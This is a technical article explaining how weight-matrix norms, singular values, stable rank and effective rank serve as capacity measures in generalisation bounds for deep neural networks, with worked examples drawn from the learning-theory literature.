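# Singular values and Frobenius norms of weight matrices as measures of capacity in deep networks

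## Why the size of the weights might matter more than their number

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Most of the weights sit in rectangular arrays, or matrices, and training sets their values from examples. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to work out from the trained matrices how complicated the network's function is, and from that how well the network will do on examples outside its training set. Counting the weights is the simplest approach, but it fails, which is the first reason to measure their size instead. Size can be measured entry by entry or through each matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches the vectors it multiplies.

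### Layers, training and the generalisation gap

A layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W and then applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry of the result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If W has the rows (1, −2) and (3, 1) and the input is (1, 1), the product is (−1, 4) and the layer's output is (0, 4). A network of d layers chains these steps:

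f(x) = W_d φ(W_{d−1} φ(… φ(W_1 x))),

where φ is the ReLU. Without φ the whole chain would collapse into a single matrix. In a classifier the last layer produces one score per class, and the prediction is the class with the highest score.

Training starts with random weights and a loss, a number that is large when the correct classes get low scores. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples (stochastic gradient descent). Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

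The training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the same share on fresh examples from the same source, and it estimates the error on new data in general. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, define the generalisation gap as the error on new data minus the training error. Large networks often reach zero training error, and the gap then equals the error on new data.

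The margin measures how decisively a network classifies an example, which the error rate does not. It is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. If a picture of a cat gets 5.0 for "cat", 3.5 for "dog" and 1.0 for "truck", its margin is 1.5. A misclassified picture has a negative margin. Because the smallest margin in a training set depends on a single odd example, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues used the fifth percentile of the margins in their experiments in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017).

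The size of the weights means little without the margin. Multiplying the last matrix by ten makes every score ten times larger but changes no prediction. Training also increases the scores. Once the training error is zero, the usual loss (cross-entropy) can still fall if the scores grow, so the weights keep growing for as long as training runs. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the raw size of the weights then mostly reflects when training stopped, so they divide it by the margin.

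### Why counting weights fails

Classical learning theory uses the capacity of a class of functions, here all the functions that one architecture can compute with some choice of weights. Capacity is roughly the largest number of examples that the class can fit even when the labels are random. For two labels, the VC dimension formalizes this as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. If capacity is small compared with the number of training examples, a good fit is unlikely to be luck, and the gap between training and test error is probably small. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, so this theory gives no useful guarantee for a network with far more weights than examples.

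In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image classifier with 1,649,402 weights on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With the true labels, and without weight decay or data augmentation, it correctly classified every training image and 85.75% of the test images. With random labels, it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, no better than guessing.

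The same architecture, with the same number of weights, produced a gap of about 14 percentage points in one case and about 90 in the other, so no quantity that depends only on the architecture can distinguish the two networks. Other architectures can also fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any set of outputs on n examples with d input values each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in their classifier.

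Counting weights can also wrongly predict whether a larger network will have a higher test error. Neyshabur and colleagues describe cases in which adding hidden units, and hence weights, lowers the test error even though the training error can't fall any further. Nor does a small number of parameters guarantee low capacity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) cites the family of curves sin(αx), which has a single adjustable parameter and an infinite VC dimension. This flexibility comes from the size of α, which can be arbitrarily large, allowing the curve to oscillate fast enough to fit any pattern of labels.

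The classical theorems are still valid, but their guarantee must hold for every possible source of data, and large networks don't meet the conditions for it. The random-label experiment shows that the capacity of the whole architecture cannot explain why some trained networks generalise.

### From the class to the single network

A complexity measure is a number computed from one trained network, and it is meant to increase with the generalisation gap. It may use the training data but not test data. Two networks with the same architecture can therefore differ in complexity, even though they have the same number of weights.

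A measure of one network's weights relates to capacity indirectly, through a class of networks. Suppose a network scores 12 on some measure, and consider all networks of the same architecture that score 12 or less. If this class can express few functions, it has small capacity, and the resulting guarantee applies to the original network as well. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that even the well-known norm-based theorems link generalisation to a class of networks, and the trained network's weights only determine which class to consider. Calling a network "simple" because its weights are small therefore proves nothing until someone shows that networks with small weights cannot fit much.

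Neyshabur and colleagues also list empirical criteria for a good capacity measure. It should be much lower for networks trained on true labels than on random ones, and it should fall when extra hidden units improve generalisation. Among networks that reach zero training error by different training methods, it should be lower for those that generalise better.

### Bartlett's result on weight size

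A linear score, w · x, shows why the size of the weights might matter. Suppose two training inputs lie 0.01 apart but carry opposite labels. To give one a score of +1 and the other −1, the score must change by 2 over a distance of 0.01, so the vector w must have a length of at least 200. Much smaller weights are enough if close neighbours share a label. Random labels separate close neighbours more often than real labels do, so they tend to require larger weights. *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2017) restates the known result that the error term for linear predictors scales as MB/√m, with no explicit dependence on the number of weights. Here M limits the length of the weight vector, B limits the length of the inputs and m is the number of examples.

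Peter Bartlett, then at the Australian National University, carried the idea over to neural networks in 1996. Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, considered networks of sigmoid units, whose output is a smooth function that levels off at both ends, and assumed that the magnitudes of the weights into each unit sum to at most A. With high probability, the error on new data is then at most the share of training examples that the network fails to classify correctly by a chosen margin, plus a term that grows as

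(cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) · √((log n)/m),

where ℓ is the number of layers, n the number of input values, m the number of examples and c a constant. (The expression leaves out some logarithmic factors and the dependence on the margin.) A layer may have any number of units.

For two layers, the term is proportional to A³√((log n)/m). With n = 3,072, the number of values in a small colour image, and m = 50,000 examples, the square root is about 0.013. If all constants are set to one, the term is 0.10 for A = 2 and 0.81 for A = 4. At A = 5 it exceeds 1, and a limit above 100% error is called "vacuous" because it rules nothing out. Doubling A multiplies the term by eight, and offsetting that takes 64 times as many examples.

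The size of the output weights can limit a network's capacity regardless of how many hidden units it has. Suppose each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1, and the magnitudes of the output weights sum to 4. A lemma that goes back to the mathematician Bernard Maurey guarantees that 4 times the average of some 64 units, with repeats and sign changes allowed, matches the network's output to within 0.5 (root mean square over the sample). This holds whether the hidden layer has a hundred units or a million, so at that level of accuracy the wide network is no more flexible than a small one.

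Bartlett's proof requires units with bounded output, but the ReLU units common in modern networks have no upper bound. The exponent on A also grows quickly with depth. With five layers it is 15, so doubling A multiplies the term by more than 32,000. The result gives a plausible reason why networks with many small weights might generalise, and a form for later theorems to improve on, but it does not come close to a usable error estimate for a deep network.

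A newer theorem also connects the size of the weights with simplicity. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied networks that apply the same layers in a loop and store weights at fixed precision. He proved that the smallest total weight size that can compute a function matches the length K of the shortest program for it, up to a factor of log K. This result depends heavily on the fixed precision. Because no nonzero weight can be smaller than some fixed step, a limit on total size also limits how many weights can be nonzero, so the theorem is partly about the number of weights. It also applies to the network with the smallest total weight size for a function, which training may not find.

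### Weight decay as evidence

Bartlett took the theorem as support for weight decay, which keeps the weights small during training. Zhang and colleagues tested weight decay and found modest effects. On CIFAR-10, switching it off changed test accuracy by less than two points in every comparison. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, switching it off lowered accuracy by about seven points when no other regularisation was in use. Most of their networks could still fit random labels with weight decay on. They concluded that such penalties help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation.

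Weight decay has a stronger effect on language models that see the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens (word fragments) and found that at the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million. When they raised weight decay to as much as 3.2 and retuned the learning rate and number of passes over the data, loss on held-out text fell steadily as the models grew. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimate that a weight decay of 1.0 cuts the overfitting caused by repeated data by about 70%. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion was fair for their image classifiers, but it understates how much weight decay can help when data are scarce relative to model size.

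Even if weight decay had a strong effect, that would not make weight size a good complexity measure. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether penalising a quantity improves a given network from whether smaller values of it go with better generalisation across many networks. Weight decay can improve a network even if the sum of squared weights does not track generalisation across networks. An important reason the sum can fail to do so is that it can change a great deal without changing the function the network computes.

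### Proving a bound and ranking models

Researchers want a complexity measure to do two things. It should give a generalisation bound, which is a proved upper limit on the gap that holds with high probability over random draws of the training sample. It should also rank trained networks correctly, from the smallest gap to the largest. Three invented models show how a measure can do well on one of these and badly on the other.

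| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation gap (points) | 4 | 9 | 14 | |
| Measure P | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Measure Q | 60 | 45 | 30 | −1 |
| Measure R | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The last column gives a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models and ignores how far apart the values are. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of models on which the orderings agree, minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. Measure P agrees with the gap on A and B and on A and C, but puts B above C when the gap is larger for C, so its τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. A τ of 1 means the orderings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other; unrelated orderings give values near 0. Spearman's ρ, the other common rank correlation, is computed from the differences between each model's two ranks and is 0.5 for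 measure P.

Measure Q is a correct upper limit on the true gap for all three models, but it ranks them in reverse order. Measure R is useless as an upper limit, although it ranks the models perfectly.

Measure Q has real counterparts. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and found that a bound built from the largest stretching factor of each layer had a strong negative correlation with the gap. The theorem behind such a bound can still be correct. Norm-based bounds for deep networks are generally vacuous, as *Bound to Disagree* (2026) notes, and when the limit is several thousand per cent, the true gap can rise or fall without exceeding it. In *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, Zhang and Louis (2025) therefore advise treating these quantities as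 diagnostics for comparing networks, whether or not they come with a proof.

Jiang and colleagues warn that a training choice such as network width can change both the measure and the generalization gap, so the two can be correlated even if neither affects the other. A high rank correlation (τ) across models that differ mainly in width may therefore show only that the measure depends on width.

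## Measures computed from a single weight matrix

The bound that ranked Jiang and colleagues' classifiers so badly was computed from the largest singular value of each layer's matrix. Researchers also use other measures that summarize all of a matrix's singular values in a single number, and two of these can give very different results for the same matrix.

### Singular values

The matrix with rows (1, −2) and (3, 1), used earlier as an example of a layer, turns the circle of all inputs of length 1 into an ellipse. The singular values σ₁ ≈ 3.19 and σ₂ ≈ 2.19 are the lengths of the ellipse's longer and shorter half-axes. The input at about (0.98, 0.19) lands on a tip of the longer axis, and the input at about (−0.19, 0.98) lands on a tip of the shorter one. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are their outputs. Every matrix has perpendicular input directions of this kind, in any number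 of dimensions.

The singular value decomposition puts this in a formula:

W = UΣVᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The factors of UΣVᵀ act on an input from right to left. First, Vᵀ rotates (and perhaps reflects) the input so that the principal directions v₁, v₂, … line up with the coordinate axes. The diagonal matrix Σ then stretches each axis by its singular value, and U rotates the result. An m×n matrix has as many singular values as its smaller dimension, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. The sum on the right splits the matrix into pieces of rank one. Keeping only the first k pieces gives the best approximation of rank k (Rudelson and Vershynin, 2008, *Sampling from large matrices*), and its largest error for any input of length 1 is σₖ₊₁.

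Rotations do not change lengths, so any measure based only on singular values can be studied on diagonal matrices. Three 4×4 examples are enough here:

- the single-direction matrix, with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0)
- the identity matrix, with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1)
- the lopsided matrix, with singular values (√3, 1/√3, 1/√3, 1/√3), or about (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58)

### Three norms from one formula

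The Schatten p-norm raises each singular value to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root:

(σ₁ᵖ + σ₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p).

Setting p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm, and setting p = 1 gives the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. As p grows, the largest singular value dominates the sum, and the norm approaches the spectral norm. *Estimation in high dimensions* (2014) treats the three as matrix versions of the ℓ₂, ℓ₁ and ℓ∞ norms of a vector.

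The Frobenius norm also equals the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it can be computed without a decomposition. For the 2×2 matrix above, the squared entries add up to 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15, and so do the squared singular values, 10.19 + 4.81. All three diagonal matrices have a Frobenius norm of 2, so ordinary weight decay, which penalises the squared Frobenius norm, penalises them equally.

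The spectral norm is 2 for the single-direction matrix, 1 for the identity and 1.73 for the lopsided matrix. It limits how far apart a layer can move two nearby inputs. If the inputs are 0.01 apart, the outputs are at most 0.01 · ‖W‖₂ apart, because the ReLU never increases a distance. The Frobenius norm determines the average effect of W on the length of an input. If x has length 1 and a random direction, the squared length of Wx averages ‖W‖_F²/n, where n is the number of input values. This average is 1 for all three matrices, but the maximum squared length is 4, 1 and 3, respectively.

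The nuclear norm is 2 for the single-direction matrix, 4 for the identity and 3.46 for the lopsided matrix. It is large when many directions are active, so researchers penalise it to favour low rank. *Spectral Weight Decay* (Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov, 2026) compares this penalty with ordinary weight decay. A step of ordinary weight decay multiplies every singular value by the same factor, whereas the paper's nuclear-norm step subtracts the same amount from each. Subtracting 0.1 shrinks the lopsided matrix's largest singular value by 6% and each of the others by 17%.

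The spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm, which is at most the nuclear norm. For a matrix of rank r, the Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm, and the nuclear norm is at most √r times the Frobenius norm. All three norms are equal for a matrix of rank 1. For the 4×4 identity they are 1, 2 and 4, so both ratios reach the maximum of √4 = 2. The ratio between two norms therefore gives some indication of how many directions a matrix uses.

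### Stable rank

The stable rank is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm:

‖W‖_F² / ‖W‖₂² = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

It is 4/4 = 1 for the single-direction matrix, 4/1 = 4 for the identity and 4/3 ≈ 1.33 for the lopsided matrix.

Rudelson and Vershynin introduced the stable rank, which they called "numerical rank", to study low-rank approximation of matrices too large to fit in a computer's memory. They showed that if a matrix has stable rank r, a random sample of on the order of r log r rows is enough for a good low-rank approximation, provided that rows with larger norms are more likely to be sampled. The best earlier result needed on the order of r² rows.

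The ordinary rank would have been a poor choice because tiny changes to a matrix can alter it. Replacing the three zeros on the diagonal of the single-direction matrix with 0.001 raises its rank from 1 to 4, but raises its stable rank only from 1 to 1.00000075.

The terminology is still inconsistent. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, use "numerical rank" for the number of singular values above a small threshold, and note that the stable rank has also been called "effective rank". They also show that the stable rank lacks basic properties of the rank. Deleting a column never raises the rank, but deleting the first column of the lopsided matrix raises its stable rank from 1.33 to 3. Multiplying by an invertible matrix preserves the rank but can move the stable rank to its maximum or minimum.

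*A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio* (2026) expresses the stable rank as 1/p₁, where p₁ is the strongest direction's share of the squared Frobenius norm. The stable rank therefore depends only on this share. For the lopsided matrix, p₁ is 3/4. A matrix with singular values (√3, 1, 0, 0) has the same Frobenius norm, spectral norm and stable rank as the lopsided matrix, although two of its four singular values are zero.

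A low stable rank can mean that a matrix stretches its inputs more strongly, though it is easily mistaken for a sign of simplicity. By definition, ‖W‖₂ = ‖W‖_F / √(stable rank), so if the Frobenius norm stays fixed, the spectral norm must rise as the stable rank falls. *MSign* (Ren, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to explain failed training runs. In a language model with 5 million weights, the stable rank of the early layers dropped sharply around step 20,000, just before the gradients grew out of control.

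### Effective rank

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, came from signal processing, where many problems require finding the settings that make a matrix lose rank. Standard optimisation methods cannot minimise the rank itself, because it moves in whole steps. They therefore defined a version that varies continuously. Divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, which gives shares p₁, p₂, … that add up to 1. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

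exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …).

The singular values of the lopsided matrix sum to 3.46, so the shares are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6. The entropy is ½ ln 2 + ½ ln 6 = 1.24, and its exponential is √12, or 3.46. (That the nuclear norm has the same value is a coincidence.)

| | Single-direction | Identity | Lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 |
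| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spectral norm | 2 | 1 | 1.73 |
| Nuclear norm | 2 | 4 | 3.46 |
| Rank | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Stable rank | 1 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Effective rank | 1 | 4 | 3.46 |

The effective rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and it equals the rank only when all the nonzero singular values are the same. Roy and Vetterli also interpreted fractional values, using a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. With R independent random vectors of four components each, describing all products of their components takes 4ᴿ coefficients. But if the vectors' variances along the principal directions are proportional to the lopsided matrix's singular values, a number of coefficients that grows roughly as 3.46ᴿ is enough to make the error vanish as R grows. So each vector contributes, on average, 3.46 significant dimensions out of four.

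### Why the two ranks disagree

The lopsided matrix has a stable rank of little more than one and an effective rank of nearly four. Part of the difference arises because the stable rank uses squared singular values, and squaring raises the largest one's share of the total from 1/2 to 3/4. The rest arises because the stable rank depends only on that share, while the entropy used in the effective rank also depends on the smaller singular values.

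Other definitions give values in between. Ipsen and Saibaba's "intrinsic dimension", which for this matrix is the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm, is 2. Computing the entropy from squared singular values gives 2.31. The participation ratio, (Σσ²)²/Σσ⁴, gives 1.71. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) applies the same formula to the variances of a layer's activations instead of its weights. A claim about a network's "effective dimension" is therefore hard to interpret without the formula.

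Stable rank and effective rank can differ greatly for large matrices. If a 1,000×1,000 matrix has one singular value of 1 and 999 singular values of 0.01, its stable rank is 1.1 and its effective rank is about 720.

Whether the effective rank or the stable rank is more useful depends on the purpose. Andriianov and colleagues compressed language models by reducing the rank of each matrix. They found that reducing it to the effective rank preserved the model's quality, while going lower quickly damaged it. They rejected the stable rank because it can stay near 1 when one singular value dominates, even if many other directions are active. But 999 directions that shrink everything a hundredfold hardly affect how far a layer can push two nearby inputs apart.

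Neither measure depends on the overall scale of the matrix, so multiplying every entry by ten leaves both unchanged. These measures and all Schatten norms also do not depend on the singular vectors. If a layer stretches one direction a hundredfold, their values are the same whether every training image has a large component in that direction or none does.

### The baseline of an untrained matrix

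Before training, a weight matrix is random, but its measures are predictable. Suppose the entries of an n×n matrix are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/n, which is close to common practice for square layers. The squared Frobenius norm is then the sum of n² squares that average 1/n each, so it is about n.

*Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) presents the Bai-Yin law, which gives the approximate spectral norm of a large random matrix. If the entries of an N×n matrix have variance 1, the largest singular value is close to √N + √n. For a square matrix this is 2√n, which becomes 2 when the variance is reduced to 1/n. The approximation is accurate even at moderate sizes. For n = 512, the spectral norm is below 2.14 with a probability of at least 97%. The stable rank is therefore about n/2² = n/4, or 128 for a 512×512 layer.

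A stable rank far below the size of the matrix is therefore not evidence of learning, because a random matrix has one too. The singular values of a large random square matrix lie between 0 and 2, with a density shaped like a quarter of a circle. Integrating over this density gives an effective rank of about 0.80n, or 412 for the same layer, which is three times the stable rank before training begins.

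The baseline also depends on the shape of the matrix. Bai and Yin's law gives a stable rank of about 256 for an untrained 1,024×1,024 matrix but about 455 for a 4,096×1,024 one, even though both have rank 1,024. To compare layers, some researchers divide a measure by its largest possible value. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) does this with the effective rank, but an untrained square matrix then scores 0.80 rather than 1.

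### What training changes

In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Martin and Mahoney followed two 512×512 layers of a small network as it learned to classify CIFAR-10 images. In the second of these, most singular values kept their quarter-circle shape, but a few moved well beyond its edge. The largest squared singular value rose from about 3.2 to about 7.2. The Frobenius norm barely changed, so the stable rank fell by roughly half.

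Martin and Mahoney also tracked an entropy computed from the squared singular values and scaled so that its maximum is 1. It fell only from about 0.92 to just below 0.91. Random-matrix theory predicts the starting value, 1 − 1/(2 ln 512) = 0.92. The fall is equivalent to going from about 311 equally strong directions to 292, a drop of 6%. The strongest direction roughly doubled its share of the squared Frobenius norm, which halved the stable rank, but that share was still under 2%, too small to change the entropy much.

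Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, tested how closely the singular values of trained weight matrices resemble those of random matrices. In a trained 512×512 layer, the spacings between neighbouring singular values matched the predictions for a random matrix. Most singular vectors also looked like noise, and only those with the largest singular values clearly differed from it. Thamm and colleagues caution that a match does not prove that a layer learned nothing, because a network that learns to copy another network with random weights will look random even if the copy is perfect.

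Later work on transformers, the architecture behind most language models, found that layers of one network can differ greatly in how closely their spectra match those of random matrices. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) reports that, in one trained image transformer, the random-matrix curve covers 99.73% of one matrix's spectrum and 73% of another's. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) finds that in the language models Bert, Pythia and Llama-8B, query matrices, which help determine which words a model draws on, have large outliers, while the matrices that process the result of that step stay close to random.

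Staats and colleagues also found that the smallest singular values carry information. In Pythia's feed-forward matrices, removing the smallest tenth of the singular values hurt the model more than removing a tenth from the middle of the range. These matrices are rectangular, so their singular values all start well above zero, and training can suppress a direction by shrinking its singular value. The stable rank barely changes when this happens. The effective rank falls slightly, but it would fall in the same way if the direction had become useless.

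The spectrum generally becomes more concentrated during training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the top singular values grow disproportionately and the effective rank falls. In the language models studied in *Logic Before Language* (2026), the stable rank of the attention matrices drops sharply early in training and then levels off.

### Computing the measures

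Computing the Frobenius norm takes one pass over the entries, about 17 million multiplications for a 4,096×4,096 matrix. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, which power iteration can find without computing the others. The method starts from a random vector x, multiplies it by W and then by Wᵀ, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Before rescaling, each round multiplies the part of x along the right singular vector vᵢ by σᵢ², so the part along v₁ gradually dominates and the length of Wx approaches σ₁.

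For the lopsided matrix, σ₁² is 3 and the other squared singular values are 1/3, so each round multiplies the component along the strongest direction by nine relative to the others. Starting from (½, ½, ½, ½), the estimate of the spectral norm is 1.000 at first, 1.704 after one round and 1.7317 after two; the true value is 1.7321. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early overestimates the stable rank. Convergence is slower when the top singular values are close together, as they are in an untrained layer.

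The nuclear norm and the effective rank depend on every singular value and normally require a full decomposition. For an n×n matrix, the number of multiplications this takes grows as n³, so a 4,096×4,096 matrix needs some multiple of 69 billion, against about 34 million for one round of power iteration. That is practical for a finished network but slow at every training step. Andriianov and colleagues needed only the product UVᵀ for their nuclear-norm penalty, and they approximated it with five rounds of Newton–Schulz iteration, which uses only matrix multiplications and additions and so runs quickly on graphics processors. The weights of a convolutional layer form a four-dimensional array, and the singular values depend on how one turns that array into a matrix.

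## How norms and ranks enter generalisation bounds

A generalisation bound for a deep network has to combine measures of the separate layers into one number. Most theorems from 2015 to 2018 multiply one norm per layer, and this product is the main reason their bounds are so far above networks' actual errors. Newer theorems rely more on the rank of the matrices, which lowers the bounds, but for large networks they are still above 100% error.

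Most of these bounds share one form. With high probability over the training sample,

error on new data ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + C/(γ√m),

where m is the number of training examples and C depends on the weights and on the length of the inputs. A larger γ shrinks the last term but puts more training examples below the margin. The last term equals 1 when m = (C/γ)². With fewer examples than that, the limit exceeds 100% and the bound is vacuous, so (C/γ)² is the number of examples that a bound requires before it rules anything out.

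### Rademacher complexity

Toss a coin for each training input and write down +1 or −1. Then search the class for the function whose outputs agree best with these random signs, and record the average of sign times output. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of this best average:

R = E max_f (1/m) Σᵢ εᵢ f(xᵢ),

where εᵢ is the sign for input xᵢ. If the outputs are always +1 or −1 and the class can produce every pattern of signs, R is 1. If the class contains a single function, R is 0, because random signs agree with a fixed function only half the time.

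*Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017) starts from a standard theorem that uses R to bound the error on new data. That error is at most a margin-based training error, plus 2R, plus 3√(ln(1/δ)/2m), where m is the number of training examples and δ is the probability that the bound fails. R here is measured on the class after a loss function has converted its margins to numbers between 0 and 1. For m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.02, so the gap between the training error and the bound depends almost entirely on R.

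Linear scores show how a norm enters the bound. For a weight vector w, the average of sign times output over the m inputs is w · v, where v is the average of the inputs after each is multiplied by its random sign. Among weight vectors of length M, the one pointing along v maximises this average, giving M times the length of v. Random signs mostly cancel, so if no input is longer than B, the expected length of v is at most B/√m and the expected maximum is at most MB/√m.

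### Peeling off layers

For a deep network, the same argument can remove one layer at a time. If the last layer's Frobenius norm is at most M_d, its best choice again multiplies the length of an average vector by M_d. That average involves the ReLU outputs of the layer below. A general inequality removes the ReLU at the cost of a factor of 2, and what remains is the same problem for a network with one layer fewer. After d rounds, the complexity is at most of order

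B · 2^d · ‖W₁‖_F · ‖W₂‖_F ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F / √m.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved this bound in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. Strictly, the norms in this and the other formulas here are limits that define the class. The depth of the network appears in the bound, but the width of the layers does not. In a ten-layer network, the factor 2^d alone multiplies the required number of examples by about a million, even if every norm is 1.

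An example in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* suggests that this factor comes from the proof. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir consider networks in which every layer after the first has a single weight. These networks compute the same functions as one ReLU unit, so their complexity is MB/√m at any depth, where M bounds the product of the norms.

Golowich and colleagues reduced 2^d to √d with a change to the peeling argument. Let Z be the best total of sign times output. They bound (1/λ) ln E exp(λZ), which is never smaller than the expected value of Z. Peeling still costs a factor of 2 per layer, but the factors now sit inside the logarithm, where 2^d becomes d ln 2. The total then has one part that falls with λ, (d ln 2)/λ, and another that grows with it. The best λ balances them and gives

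B · √d · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F / √m.

They also removed the explicit dependence on depth, on the condition that the product of Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of spectral norms. Suppose the ratio of the two products is 10 in a network of 50 layers. Then in at least one layer the Frobenius norm is at most 10^(1/50), or about 1.05, times the spectral norm, so that layer's stable rank is at most 1.1. The layer's output carries little more than one number, so a shallow network followed by a function of one variable can approximate the whole network. However, this bound decreases more slowly, with the fourth root of m, so halving it takes 16 times as many examples instead of four times as many.

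The condition is hard to meet. As Golowich and colleagues point out, if every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the product of the norms over d layers is 2^d. An untrained 512×512 layer has a Frobenius norm of about 22.6, and ten such layers give a product of 3.5 × 10¹³.

Any bound that covers all networks with given Frobenius norms must depend on the product of those norms. Golowich and colleagues proved that the complexity of this class is at least of order B · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_d‖_F / √m. If only the spectral norms are fixed, the lower bound contains their product and an extra factor of √h, where h is the width, because a matrix can then have h singular values that all equal its spectral norm. Controlling spectral norms alone therefore cannot give a width-independent bound. These lower bounds apply to the worst functions in a class, and a particular trained network may generalise much better.

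### Spectral complexity

The product of the spectral norms limits how far the whole network can move two nearby inputs apart. It can be far smaller than the product of Frobenius norms, and Bartlett and colleagues built their bound on it. They define the spectral complexity as

‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_d‖₂ · [ Σᵢ ( ‖Wᵢᵀ − Mᵢᵀ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂ )^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

The norm in the numerator is the sum of the lengths of the rows of Wᵢ − Mᵢ, where each row holds the incoming weights of one unit. Mᵢ is a reference matrix fixed before training, which Bartlett and colleagues set to zero for an ordinary network. Apart from constants and logarithms, the last term of the bound is B/(γ√m) times the spectral complexity.

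Their proof counts the networks needed to cover the class. A cover at accuracy ε is a finite set of networks such that, for every network in the class, some member of the set produces outputs on the training data that differ by at most ε in total. The logarithm of the size of the smallest cover takes the place of the number of weights in classical theory. For a single layer, the proof uses Maurey's lemma to replace the weight matrix with an average of a few simple matrices. The logarithm of the number of such averages grows as the square of the ratio of the layer's row-length norm to the permitted error. The lemma also explains why wide hidden layers need not add capacity.

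The total output error ε must then be divided among the layers. An error in layer i is multiplied by at most the product of the spectral norms of all later layers before it reaches the output. Let tᵢ be the row-length norm of layer i times the spectral norms of all the other layers. Allowing layer i to contribute an output error of eᵢ adds a term proportional to (tᵢ/eᵢ)² to the logarithm of the cover size. The sum of these terms is smallest when eᵢ is proportional to tᵢ^(2/3), which makes it proportional to (Σ tᵢ^(2/3))³/ε². This minimisation produces the unusual exponents in the spectral complexity. Dudley's integral over ε then converts the cover sizes into a bound on the Rademacher complexity.

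The bound no longer has a factor exponential in depth, but it still depends on depth. Each ratio in the sum is at least 1, so the correction term is at least d^(3/2) and the required number of examples grows at least as d³. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether the correction term is necessary. Of the terms in their formula, only the product of spectral norms appears in the lower bound they proved.

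*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that a valid bound cannot include the margin without the product of the weight matrices' norms, because scaling up the weights would then lower the bound without changing any prediction. In the actual bound, the product grows by the same factor as the margin.

### PAC-Bayes and the sum of stable ranks

*A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) derives a similar bound by considering how much random noise can be added to the weights without changing the outputs much. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) If small changes to the weights hardly alter the outputs, the exact values of the weights matter little, and they can encode less about the chance features of the training sample.

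A PAC-Bayes theorem needs two probability distributions over networks. The prior is fixed before anyone sees the training data. The posterior may depend on the data, and here it is the trained network plus random noise. The average error of the noisy networks on new data is at most their average training error plus

2 √( 2(KL + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) ),

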